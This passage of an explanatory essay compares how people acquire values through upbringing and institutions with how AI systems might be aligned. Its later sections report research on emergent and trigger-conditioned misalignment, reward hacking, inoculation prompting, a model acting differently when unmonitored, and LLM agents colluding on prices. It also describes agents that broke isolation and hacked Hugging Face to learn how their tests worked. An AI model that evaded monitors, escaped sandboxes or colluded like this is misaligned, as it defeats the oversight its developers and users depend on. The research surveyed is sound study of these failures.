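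Pope thinks people don't always pursue what their brains reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure if it also killed someone they loved, and he counts this refusal as misalignment with the reward. Similar misalignment in an AI would be unwelcome to a developer who hopes the system will want exactly what its training rewarded.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain learns, had already argued that a lifetime's learning is a better guide to AI than evolution is, but he draws a less hopeful conclusion from it. In his view, children come to care about people partly because they are born with social drives, such as those behind sympathy and the wish for approval. Evolution built these drives, and nobody yet understands them well enough to write them into a machine's reward function. So the human example shows that learning can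 produce kindness when it starts from the right innate rewards, but doesn't guarantee that it will with different rewards.

The simulated agent on the grid illustrates Byrnes's point, because it would have had nothing to internalise if it hadn't valued the caregiver's approval from the start. His argument applies most clearly to a system that learns mainly from rewards. A language model also learns from text by people with ordinary social drives, and it may pick up much of their kind behaviour without acquiring the drives. It is unclear how well that behaviour would last in situations the text doesn't cover.

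### People who know the rules and don't care

Some people grow up among ordinary moral influences and still lack concern for others. In 2010 the psychologist Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, a condition that involves little empathy or remorse. The offenders' judgements about what was permissible were much like other people's. The study was small, and some earlier work had found that such offenders were worse at telling moral rules from conventions. But the result fits Byrnes's account well, because these offenders seem to have acquired moral knowledge without acquiring concern for others.

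The critics are right that the usual methods of upbringing failed for them. A plausible cause is that these methods rely on a drive these people lack. Whether an AI has such a drive, or something with the same function, depends on how developers build and train it.

### Learning the wrong values well

Moral learning can also work as it should and still produce terrible values. In a slaveholding society, a girl who correctly inferred how the adults around her weighed people's interests would learn that they gave almost no weight to the interests of enslaved people. If she then adjusted her own weights to match her parents', she would be doing what Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say children do. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and educated people such as Aristotle defended it.

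Their model does give a child a way out of bad values, since she also wants her values to fit her attachments. But many slaveholders lived in the same house as the people they enslaved, and some had been nursed by enslaved women as infants, without concluding that slavery was wrong. The slaveholders had a lot of money at stake, and a learner who profits from a belief can usually explain away a friendship that conflicts with it.

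This upbringing succeeded in passing on values, so it doesn't show that values can't be instilled. The problem is that the values were bad. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. They think our moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. "As easily" may be too strong, but a system that had learned the respectable opinion of 1750 would have helped people buy slaves.

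### Values with a suspicious history

Dale and Saad's main concern is where human values came from. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species of baobab is native to Australia), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

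According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so the fact that we hold them is no evidence that they are. Some philosophers apply this reasoning to all of morality, and others only to parts of it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it discredits egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, and François Jaquet argues that it discredits our preference for our own species.

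These arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad don't claim that they are sound. An AI could change its values because of a bad argument as well as a good one, and developers would have trouble preventing it:

- They could keep such arguments out of the training data, but a capable system would probably find them later or work them out. It might also notice the gap and infer that somebody had hidden a good reason to change its values.
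- They could train the system to accept every argument of this kind, but it would soon drop values they wanted it to keep.
- They could train it to accept only the good ones, but it might learn the wrong lesson. From an argument against favouring our own species, for example, it might conclude that tribal feelings discredit any value they produce, and stop thinking that friends and family matter.

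This is philosophical reasoning about future systems, and Dale and Saad report no experiments. They favour what they call a parliamentary approach to alignment.

Debunking arguments threaten some targets of alignment more than others. The smoker wants to quit because she wants to live longer. If she learns that her ancestors evolved a fear of death because it helped them have children, her plan to quit is still hers, and a friend who helps her is still serving her. The arguments are a bigger problem for an agent whose job is to do what is morally right, because the values it acts on need to be correct. They also matter for the smoker if her underlying intention is what she would endorse on reflection, since some people would give up a value after thinking about its origins. Dale and Saad note that an AI aligned with such people's considered preferences would also have to take debunking arguments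 into account.

### One bad habit and many others

Experiments show that training can also change a language model's apparent values far more than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, users asked for programming help and the assistant gave them code with security holes, without warning them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

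This may happen because the training changes the character the model plays. An assistant that secretly sabotages people's programs is probably malicious in other ways, so a model that learns to write like that assistant may pick up the rest of its personality. Betley and colleagues tested this with a second set of examples, in which the assistant gave the same insecure code but users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. Models trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant.

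In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then found that this reassuring result was incomplete. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, and asked them the same kinds of open-ended questions with and without some reminder of the training data.

| Training | Reminder | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recipes, of which 20% put poison in fish dishes | a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
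| GPT-4.1: ordinary conversations and 20% insecure code | answer laid out like code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1: ordinary conversations and 90% insecure code | answer laid out like code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | answer laid out like code | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | answer meant for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

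Mixing in good examples therefore hid much of the damage without removing it. Adding thousands of good examples after the bad ones worked much better, although a trace of the damage remained. The effect of the teaching examples also depended on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the questions about a class.

People's good behaviour can be just as patchy. A slaveholder might be scrupulously fair to his neighbours. But his neighbours could have predicted whom he would treat badly, whereas few people would think to check whether an assistant becomes malicious when asked to format its answer as code. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have concluded that most of these models had good values.

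### Changing what a reward means

A girl who wins at poker by bluffing doesn't usually become a liar at school, because everyone at the table has agreed that bluffing is part of the game. She would be more likely to become one if her parents paid her for deceiving them. Developers can use the same distinction when they can't stop training from rewarding some bad behaviour, by telling the model during training that the behaviour is allowed. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

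In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The cheating led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues, who discuss the work, report that this wider misbehaviour became much less common when the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was permitted. Anthropic has since used this method to train models it releases.

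*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) sketches a simple theory of why inoculation prompting works. Say that a model cheats on 5% of tasks by default and that training rewards it for cheating on 80%. Ordinary training raises the rate to 80%. But suppose the model already cheats on 70% of tasks when an instruction tells it to. Training with that instruction then has to raise the rate by only 10 points. At most those 10 points carry over to tasks without the instruction, so the model ends up cheating on no more than about 15% of them. If the instruction alone had produced a rate of 80%, training would not have needed to raise it at all.

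The theory also implies that the instruction should bring out the bad behaviour as fully as possible and the desired behaviour as little as possible, so that the training still has to teach the desired behaviour. The figures in this example are invented, and Wichers and colleagues offer the theory only as a rough approximation.

Models trained this way have still learned the bad behaviour. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well when given no instruction or when asked to be a helpful and honest assistant. They misbehaved when told they were evil, and to some degree when told they wrote code, even secure code.

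Dubiński and colleagues found even odder triggers. After similar training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the instructions called it a truth-seeking AI, though the same words did not affect the original model this way. They also used training examples that gave models a hidden tendency to claim to be Hitler, triggered by an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said Hitler 31% of the time. After training with the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying, most of them almost never gave that answer by default. With the instruction restored, they gave it nearly every time, and some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

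The results were better when the model learned from its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's conditions. After training on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when given the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. The same change helped a DeepSeek model but not one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also helped. These experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say, and they didn't use reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much hidden misalignment Anthropic's training leaves.

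Still, the experiments support the view that a learner acquires more from a reward than the rewarded behaviour. What it learns also depends on what the behaviour seemed to mean at the time, and this is true of models as well as the girl at the poker table.

### Raising a machine

Several proposals would give AI systems something closer to an upbringing. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document that mostly explains why the company wants them to behave in particular ways. It contains a short list of things Claude must never do, but otherwise favours good judgement over fixed rules. Anthropic hopes Claude will come to hold the values as its own, much as parents who explain their rules hope their children will. The constitution sets out the company's aims, and finding out whether training on it achieves them requires separate tests.

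Developers usually train a model on an enormous amount of text, then adjust its behaviour afterwards. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) think this leaves the model with superficial values that users can easily get round. They propose rewriting the training text so that the model learns values much earlier, along with everything else.

The rewritten text would describe the experiences of a single "I". The model would get an account of someone sitting down to read *Moby-Dick*, rather than the text of the book as models do now. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who cares about the woods. It would learn simple definitions of honesty first, and hard cases in journalism much later. Many of the texts would be conversations in which the "I" was a pupil, friend or family member. Aydin and colleagues expect knowledge and values learned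 together to be hard to separate.

They haven't trained a model this way, and they say their aim is to provide food for thought. One test would be to fine-tune such a model on insecure code and see whether its other behaviour got worse. Their plan relies on existing language models to rewrite the text. They argue that those models behave well as long as nobody is trying to corrupt them, but Dubiński and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers to harmless questions about fishing. A model with a hidden flaw like that might pass it on to the new model through the rewritten text.

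If the method did work, the values would be harder to remove, which Aydin and colleagues see as its main advantage. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. In a model trained this way on the best books of 1750, the views about slavery would be as hard to change as the views about honesty. *Bounded Alignment* suggests the opposite worry, that a system that keeps learning throughout its life could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour altogether.

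*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) traces the idea of educating a machine back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that programmers build something like a child's mind and teach it. The paper proposes adding explicit rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority, and the program compares possible actions from the highest priority down. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth breaks the rule about protecting life (priority 100), while lying breaks the rule about truthfulness (priority 50). The program therefore chooses to lie, without a special exception for attackers. If two actions break equally important rules, it reports that it can't decide, and a person can step in.

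Drechsler and Plump have written a small program that does this, though they haven't used it to raise a model. The program can guarantee that a choice follows from the rules and the description of the situation it receives. It can't check whether that description is right, so if another system labels manipulative advice as honest, the program will approve it. The program also checks actions from outside the model that suggests them. That model might care no more about the person in hiding than the attacker does, and it would then have every reason to describe its suggestions in whatever way got them approved.

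## How institutions align people, and whether they could align AI

Plenty of people know the rules and don't care about them, but they may still follow them. A thief who feels nothing for the shopkeeper may pay for his bread because there is a camera over the door and other customers are watching. Some writers think the main lesson of the human case for AI is that societies got acceptable conduct through institutions, without ever making everyone's values good. Institutions are sets of rules, formal or informal, with some way of judging and enforcing compliance.

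The critics' premise about underlying intentions doesn't apply to a law against theft, just as it doesn't apply to a no-smoking sign. If laws, wages and customs can make people behave acceptably, something similar might work on AI.

### Choosing a country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) responds to a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He suggests they would want a place with friends, affordable goods, work that used their skills, and little risk of robbery or violence. Few would look up how its citizens answer surveys about values.

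Hanson thinks people should choose robots in the same way. Until robots are vastly more capable than people, it matters most that both sides accept a law for settling disputes, so that robots get what they want by trading for it. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like pensioners living abroad, who have little to sell but can live well if the locals respect their savings. He expects the robots' world to be so rich that even a modest income would pay for a comfortable life.

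This depends on the robots using the same law with each other as with people. A robot that seized a person's property would then weaken the rules that protect its own. Pensioners have similar protection, since a bank that cancelled old people's savings would alarm its younger customers. But younger customers also expect to grow old, which gives them a reason to protect pensioners that robots would not have for protecting humans.

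One reader objected that anyone able to build robots that obey the law could presumably give them other values too, such as non-violence. The objection shows that "law-abiding" is ambiguous. A robot might obey the law because it values doing so, in which case someone still had to give it the right value. Or it might obey to avoid the consequences of breaking the law, in which case its obedience depends on enforcement. Another reader pointed out that the law would need an effective way to prevent power from becoming centralised.

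### Shared judgements about conduct

In *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield says the basic alignment problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. She says societies solve it by classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, through formal and informal processes, and getting people to comply, rather than by giving everyone the same innate preferences.

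Ordinary people do much of the enforcing in any society, so it matters that they expect others to back them up. A bus queue can work without anyone knowing why a man wants to board first, but the people in it need to agree that pushing in is wrong, and some of them need to be willing to say so. If half the queue thought pushing in was fine, anyone who complained might end up in an argument with the people behind her, and fewer would bother.

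Raphael Köster, Hadfield and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2022 with simulated agents that foraged for berries, some of which were slowly poisonous. The agents could punish one another for eating forbidden berries. They learned to enforce and obey a ban on the poisonous kind sooner when the rules also banned a harmless kind, apparently because the pointless rule gave them more practice. But the researchers had built in a reward for punishing rule-breakers, so the experiment doesn't explain why an agent would want to enforce a rule.

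### Paying for what can be measured

Institutions do more than prohibit things. An employer also wants work done well, often by someone she can't watch all day. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, the agent (here, the worker) has his own aims and knows things about his work that the principal (the employer) doesn't. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how an obvious solution, paying for results, can backfire even if the employer measures results accurately and nobody cheats.

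In their model, an agent divides his effort between several tasks. In the simplest case there are two, and the principal can measure only one. The agent cares only about how much effort he makes in total, and will do a certain amount for a fixed salary. He will spend time on both tasks only if an extra hour earns him the same on each. Since the unmeasured task can't earn a bonus, he will put all his effort into the measured task if it earns any bonus at all.

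Suppose a bank employee sells new accounts and also helps existing customers with their problems. Spending *n* hours a day on either task is worth $40 × √*n* to the bank, so the first hours are worth the most. She will work eight hours for her salary and divide them however her manager asks. Working *x* hours beyond that is as bad for her as losing $2.50 × *x*², so a bonus of $5 an hour persuades her to work one extra hour. (All the numbers are invented.)

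| Pay | Hours selling | Hours helping | Daily value to the bank, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 4 | 4 | $160 |
| Salary plus $5 per hour of selling | 9 | 0 | $120 |
| Salary plus $5 per hour of either | 4.5 | 4.5 | $170 |

With the bonus for selling, she works longer and the bank gets a quarter less. The last arrangement would be best, but the bank can't use it without a way to measure how much she helps customers. It might do better to pay a salary and no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when part of the work is easy to count. They also suggest splitting the job, so that one employee sells for a bonus and another helps customers for a salary.

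The employee's internalised norms can also protect the unmeasured task. If neglecting customers bothered her as much as losing $3 an hour, a $2 bonus wouldn't make her neglect them, but the $5 bonus still would.

Managers at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, pressed branch staff to sell each household as many as eight products, and staff who missed their sales targets risked losing their jobs. Thousands of employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, sometimes using made-up email addresses. By the time regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, it had dismissed about 5,300 people. It later estimated that as many as 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

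Critics could cite this case, because Wells Fargo's ethics training and its rules against opening accounts without consent weren't enough for years. Yet employees did respond strongly to another part of the institution, its sales targets, which managers enforced much harder than the rules about consent. Outside institutions eventually stopped the practice, after a newspaper investigation in 2013 and a lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles in 2015. This correction was slow, and it worked partly because money could largely repair the damage.

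### What a contract leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares reward functions with employment contracts. Practically all contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't specify what to do in every situation. The parties can't foresee everything, writing more clauses takes time and money, and some things are impossible to prove in court. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

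In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone leaves a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either, because law and custom add many obligations to the few written in it. She knows that her employer would be angry if she broke the vase, and that her colleagues, and if necessary a judge, would take the employer's side.

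English courts have long filled such gaps. In *The Moorcock* (1889), a shipowner had agreed to unload at a jetty on the Thames, where both sides knew the ship would rest on the riverbed at low tide. The ship settled on hard ground and was damaged. The contract didn't mention the riverbed, but the court held that the jetty's owners had implicitly promised to take reasonable care to find out whether the riverbed was safe. Under a test that another judge proposed in 1939, a missing term is part of the contract if both parties would have impatiently answered "Oh, of course!" had a bystander suggested it during negotiations.

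Much like the robot in Lavaland, a judge who applies this test treats the written words as evidence of what their authors were trying to achieve. So institutions do depend on reading intentions, even if a law against theft doesn't, and the people who run them are no better at it than people generally are. They manage because their mistakes can usually be corrected. The losing side can appeal, and the next shipowner can write a clause about the riverbed.

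Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need something like the box carrier's knowledge of what the people around her would find acceptable. Language models now have much of this knowledge, and any of them could explain why the vase matters, but the box carrier also expects to suffer if she breaks it.

### Agents that can read norms

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI agents to be "normatively competent", or able to recognise norms, follow them and adapt them to new situations. One method they discuss is to look for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. If everyone in a library whispers, even people who would obviously rather talk normally, there is probably a rule. Another method is to ask which rule everyone affected would agree to. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of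 a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. If it asked whether it could justify the ban to them, it might see that the rule against slurs existed to protect them.

Hadfield's talk includes the same proposal and two others. Developers could use reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that stand up in debate, and juries of ordinary people could judge what models do. The first is risky because a model rewarded for winning debates may learn to argue better without behaving better.

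Edelman and colleagues describe their general approach as still mostly theoretical, but they report a test of one part of it. Klingefjord and colleagues asked Americans how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. An AI interviewer encouraged participants to move beyond slogans and say what they would pay attention to when advising her. Some who had wanted to quote the Bible ended up caring about whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged which of these considerations was wiser in her situation. In a representative sample, 89% said the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This suggests that people might accept such a procedure, but the study didn't test whether a model would act on the result.

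### Incentives inside a single system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* proposes building an institution into the AI system itself. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, would compete for computing resources, and those that performed well would get more. The connections between modules would discourage some behaviour. For example, the rules module could increase the penalty for unchecked exploration.

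The design borrows from economics. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because every market transaction has a cost, and organising work internally is often cheaper. By the same reasoning, a system should have a few modules rather than thousands of competing parts. Armen Alchian's work on property rights suggests giving the modules clear boundaries, so that engineers can trace a failure to the module that caused it. The design is meant to make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable, but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

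The case for this design is entirely theoretical. Holmström and Milgrom's problem also applies to it, because someone has to decide what counts as good performance by each module. If the knowledge module receives resources for answers that users rate highly, it gains nothing by using them to check facts that users never check.

### A market with fines

The best experimental evidence concerns rules for groups of AI agents. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training can't guarantee good behaviour once agents have goals of their own, and that agents which behave well separately can still do harm together. They propose using monitoring, rewards and penalties to make compliance each agent's best choice. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on price-fixing.

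Language models ran two competing firms that made the same two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but each could see what the other had produced, so they could gradually divide the market, with each firm specializing in a different product.

The experiment was designed to replicate a study by Lin and colleagues, whose figures show why this is tempting. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than the other firm can, at 40 per unit instead of 50.

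| What the firms do | Total output of each product | Price | Profit per firm, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 73 | 63 | 1,444 |
| Divide the market, with one product each | 60 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Restrict output and share both products equally | 60 | 70 | 1,500 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, nobody mentioned collusion. In the second, the firms' instructions banned it. In the third, a program checked the public market results for signs of collusion and could warn a firm, then fine it, then suspend it. The rules were public, and a firm that behaved well could return to good standing.

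Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% with the enforcement program. Average collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, so milder forms persisted. The written ban alone produced no reliable improvement, much like the ethics training at Wells Fargo.

The theory behind the penalties is a simple inequality. A penalty deters collusion if

*p* × *S* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers it, *S* is what it costs the firm, and Δ*π* is what the firm gains by colluding. With the figures above, dividing the market gains each firm 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 per round. If *p* is 0.5, the penalty has to cost at least 712. If *p* is 0.1, it has to cost at least 3,560.

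The experiment is encouraging but leaves several questions open. In the third condition, firms also received a notice every round about their standing and possible penalties, so comparing the conditions doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. The collusion scale measures only how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, so two firms that took the last option in the table would score 0, even though their customers would pay the same high price as in a divided market. The models were also small, fast ones with instructions to maximise profit, so a fine was bound to matter to them.

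### Populations of agents and the institutions around them

Agents can also create institutions that nobody intended. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in internal tests of their hacking ability. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions that made them better at cooperating. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked.

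Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions in which AI agents do scientific research. One is that anyone who benefits from a shared resource should contribute to it. In MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that Törnberg runs, operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other people's. Törnberg admits that agents might write superficial reviews just to earn that right, which is another case of the two-task problem. He suggests that the reviews should also be reviewed.

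He doesn't report results yet, but he describes experiments that would be impossible with people. Researchers could give identical populations of agents the same tasks under different rules and see which rules worked best. Economists who compare countries can't do this, because countries with different laws also have different citizens and histories.

Other proposals would change human institutions along with AI. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" for a social media platform, then advertising sales, then quarterly revenue. An AI that served the platform perfectly could keep that person scrolling all evening. Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that would negotiate on behalf of thousands of users and pay AI companies according to how much those users benefited. This would require a measure of benefit that companies couldn't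 manipulate, and the paper lists this as an open question.

In the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when three AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system has done its job, but hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI against opponents that adapt to it, and to treat institutions as part of the design from the start.

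### Rules for the AI and rules for its maker

All these proposals except the intermediaries would govern AI systems mainly through rules that the systems themselves encounter, whereas existing law mostly governs the companies behind them. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

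That ruling worked on people at the airline, who cared about money and the law, so the chatbot didn't have to. The record of how institutions align people is therefore a much better guide to rules for companies than to rules for AI agents. Törnberg also wants human or organisational operators to be held accountable, because an agent can be copied or replaced too easily for a penalty against it to be effective.

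Rules give companies a reason to align their systems, but not a method for doing it. Air Canada could correct its chatbot or switch it off. If nobody knew how to make a much more capable system safe, a company might be able to comply only by not releasing it. That would still be useful, as long as the rule was strict enough and every company with such a system had to follow it.

The threat of a fine is unlikely to deter a company enough when the possible harm is enormous, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $20 billion from a system that has a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so releasing the system still looks profitable. Regulators deal with similar risks from drugs and nuclear power by requiring approval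 in advance.

### Creatures too weak to resent us

Whether institutions could get acceptable conduct from AI, as they do from most people, depends on conditions that human societies usually take for granted.

In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak ever to resist or retaliate. He thought compassion would require people to treat them gently, but that the rules of justice and property wouldn't apply, because people would gain nothing from being bound by them. If AI becomes far more powerful than people, we could be in the same position as those creatures.

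Hanson would answer that the robots still need law to deal with one another, and that this law can protect people too. This helps only if people are among those the law protects. Slaveholding societies, for example, had elaborate property law that treated enslaved people as property.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that threats can align an AI only if it values its own survival and people keep a permanent advantage in information and force. She expects people to lose that advantage, so she proposes a social contract under which deleting an AI that qualified for legal protection would be a crime. Such systems would also own their weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computing resources they run on. They would have reason to keep the peace because they would need people to maintain power grids and chip factories, and because other AI systems would help suppress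 any that tried to seize power.

The contract has to still hold after the same change in power that makes threats useless. Sekatskaya accepts that advanced systems might eventually automate all physical work, and they would then depend less on people. Letting them own computing resources could make this happen sooner. Several AI systems might police one another, but they might also find it easier to make an agreement that excluded people. She claims only that the contract has better prospects than permanent control, not that it would guarantee peace.

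### Catching breaches and making penalties matter

Rules also need someone to notice when agents break them. In some ways this should be easier with AI than with people. A company can record everything an agent does, or run the same agent a thousand times in a staged situation to see how often it cheats. But Sekatskaya cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus behaved differently when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it. Staged tests reveal little about an agent that can recognise them. Agents can also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking data, and in a market they can signal through prices and quantities.

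Trivedi and colleagues list what cooperation has usually needed to evolve: repeated dealings with identifiable partners, reputations, punishment, and enough time to correct problems before the damage builds up. AI systems often deal with others anonymously or through intermediaries. Their owners can retrain them, or run them through shell companies that hide who is responsible. A dishonest builder who moves to another town has to start again without references, but an operator could replace an agent that has a bad reputation with an identical one under a new name in minutes.

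Even a penalty that reaches the right agent may not matter to it. A fine matters to a simulated firm because the firm is instructed to make money. The obvious penalties for other systems are retraining and shutdown, but these deter only a system that cares about avoiding them, and such a system also has a reason to hide its breaches and resist correction.

People are often in the second position, and societies deal with it partly by keeping most penalties small. A driver who gets a parking ticket usually pays it, because a fine is much easier to bear than life as a fugitive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' scheme follows the same principle by giving a warning before any fine and offering a way back to good standing. Small penalties make sense for minor breaches, but they won't deter a system that stands to gain a great deal from a single large breach after which nobody could punish it.

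### When institutions stop needing people

Institutions can also stop serving people even when they work as designed. Edelman and colleagues compare a future economy run by AI with states that live on oil revenue. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes and military service have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments that can live on oil revenue have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth. If AI did most of the work and fighting, every government might be in that position, and so might companies that no longer needed human workers. Votes could still protect people, as long as elections continued to decide who governed.

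Speed is another difficulty. Trivedi and colleagues note that a company can change how its AI behaves within days, while laws and customs take months or years to catch up. Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest AI representatives that would negotiate on citizens' behalf, using a detailed model of the citizens' values. Citizens would have to trust these representatives, which would also need to be aligned.

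Oversight also depends on the skills of the people who do it. In another of Trivedi and colleagues' scenarios, young radiologists learn to read scans that an AI has already marked, and older ones gradually lose the habit of reading scans without help. The AI then learns from the doctors' confirmations of its own suggestions. A hospital could still require a doctor to approve every diagnosis long after its doctors could no longer spot a wrong one.

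## Whether a superintelligence is the harder case

A hospital can no longer correct its diagnostic AI if its doctors can't spot a wrong diagnosis. People might be in that position with a superintelligence on almost every subject. This is one reason to expect a superintelligence to be harder to align than a person. But developers can do things to a machine that no parent, employer or court can do to a person.

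| | A person | An AI system today | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | crude scans and drugs | developers can read and change every number in the network, but often can't say what it means | the same access, perhaps with even less understanding |
| Control over training | parents control a small part of a child's experience | developers choose the data and the rewards | it might go on learning after release |
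| Copies and repeated tests | one life, and she remembers the tests | identical copies, each starting fresh | it might recognise the tests |
| Ethical limits on intervention | strict | few | perhaps more, if it can suffer |
| Similarity to those doing the aligning | same species | learned largely from human text | unknown |
| Available actions | much like other people's | mostly familiar ones | some that nobody has thought of |
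| Ability to conceal | can hide a plan for years | limited, but growing | probably greater than a person's |
| Balance of power | others can usually stop her | developers can usually switch it off | it might be able to stop them |

People have far more control over how a machine develops than over how a child does. The argument that AI is harder to align rests mostly on what the finished system could do and how little it might have in common with the people checking it.

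### What developers can do to a machine

In the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, and Quintin Pope argued that the advantages are large enough to make alignment fairly easy. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes many of their points and disputes several in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

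Belrose and Pope say that someone who could observe and change everything in a brain could calculate which connections to adjust to get the desired behaviour. Parents can't do this, but developers do it to an AI's network using gradient descent. This procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each number in the network would make the output better or worse, then shifts each one a little in the better direction.

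Someone training a very simple network can be sure that a training step will make it more polite, whereas a parent can't be sure that a telling-off will do the same for a child. Suppose a network has a single number, *w*, and answers politely with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). If *w* is −0.4, about 40% of its answers are polite. Gradient descent makes polite answers more likely by raising *w* in proportion to the share of answers that are still rude. If each step equals that share, the first raises *w* to 0.2 and the proportion of polite answers to 55%, and the second raises the proportion to 66%.

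The calculation still depends on someone saying which output is better. Like rewards for answers that look honest, these judgments can leave a lot about the system's goals undecided. A system that cared about users' happiness might give the same replies throughout training as one that cared only about their pressing a thumbs-up button.

Developers can also reset a system after each test. If it would misbehave in one of every thousand situations of a certain kind, testing it in 5,000 of them gives a better than 99% chance of catching it at least once. No employer could put a job applicant through 5,000 temptations and have her forget each one before the next. But such testing helps only with the kinds of situation the testers have thought of.

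Controlling an AI is also cheaper than controlling a person. Spending $50 million to make one employee perfectly reliable would be absurd, but for a model with a million copies, that is $50 per copy. The law also forbids employers to put electrodes in an employee's brain to make him more devoted, whereas the equivalent experiment on a model is routine. That may change. Byrnes expects more people to decide it is unethical to build only subservient AI systems with no rights or aspirations of their own.

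None of these advantages depends on the developers having good intentions. A dictator would also find a controllable AI very useful.

### Retraining ten failures

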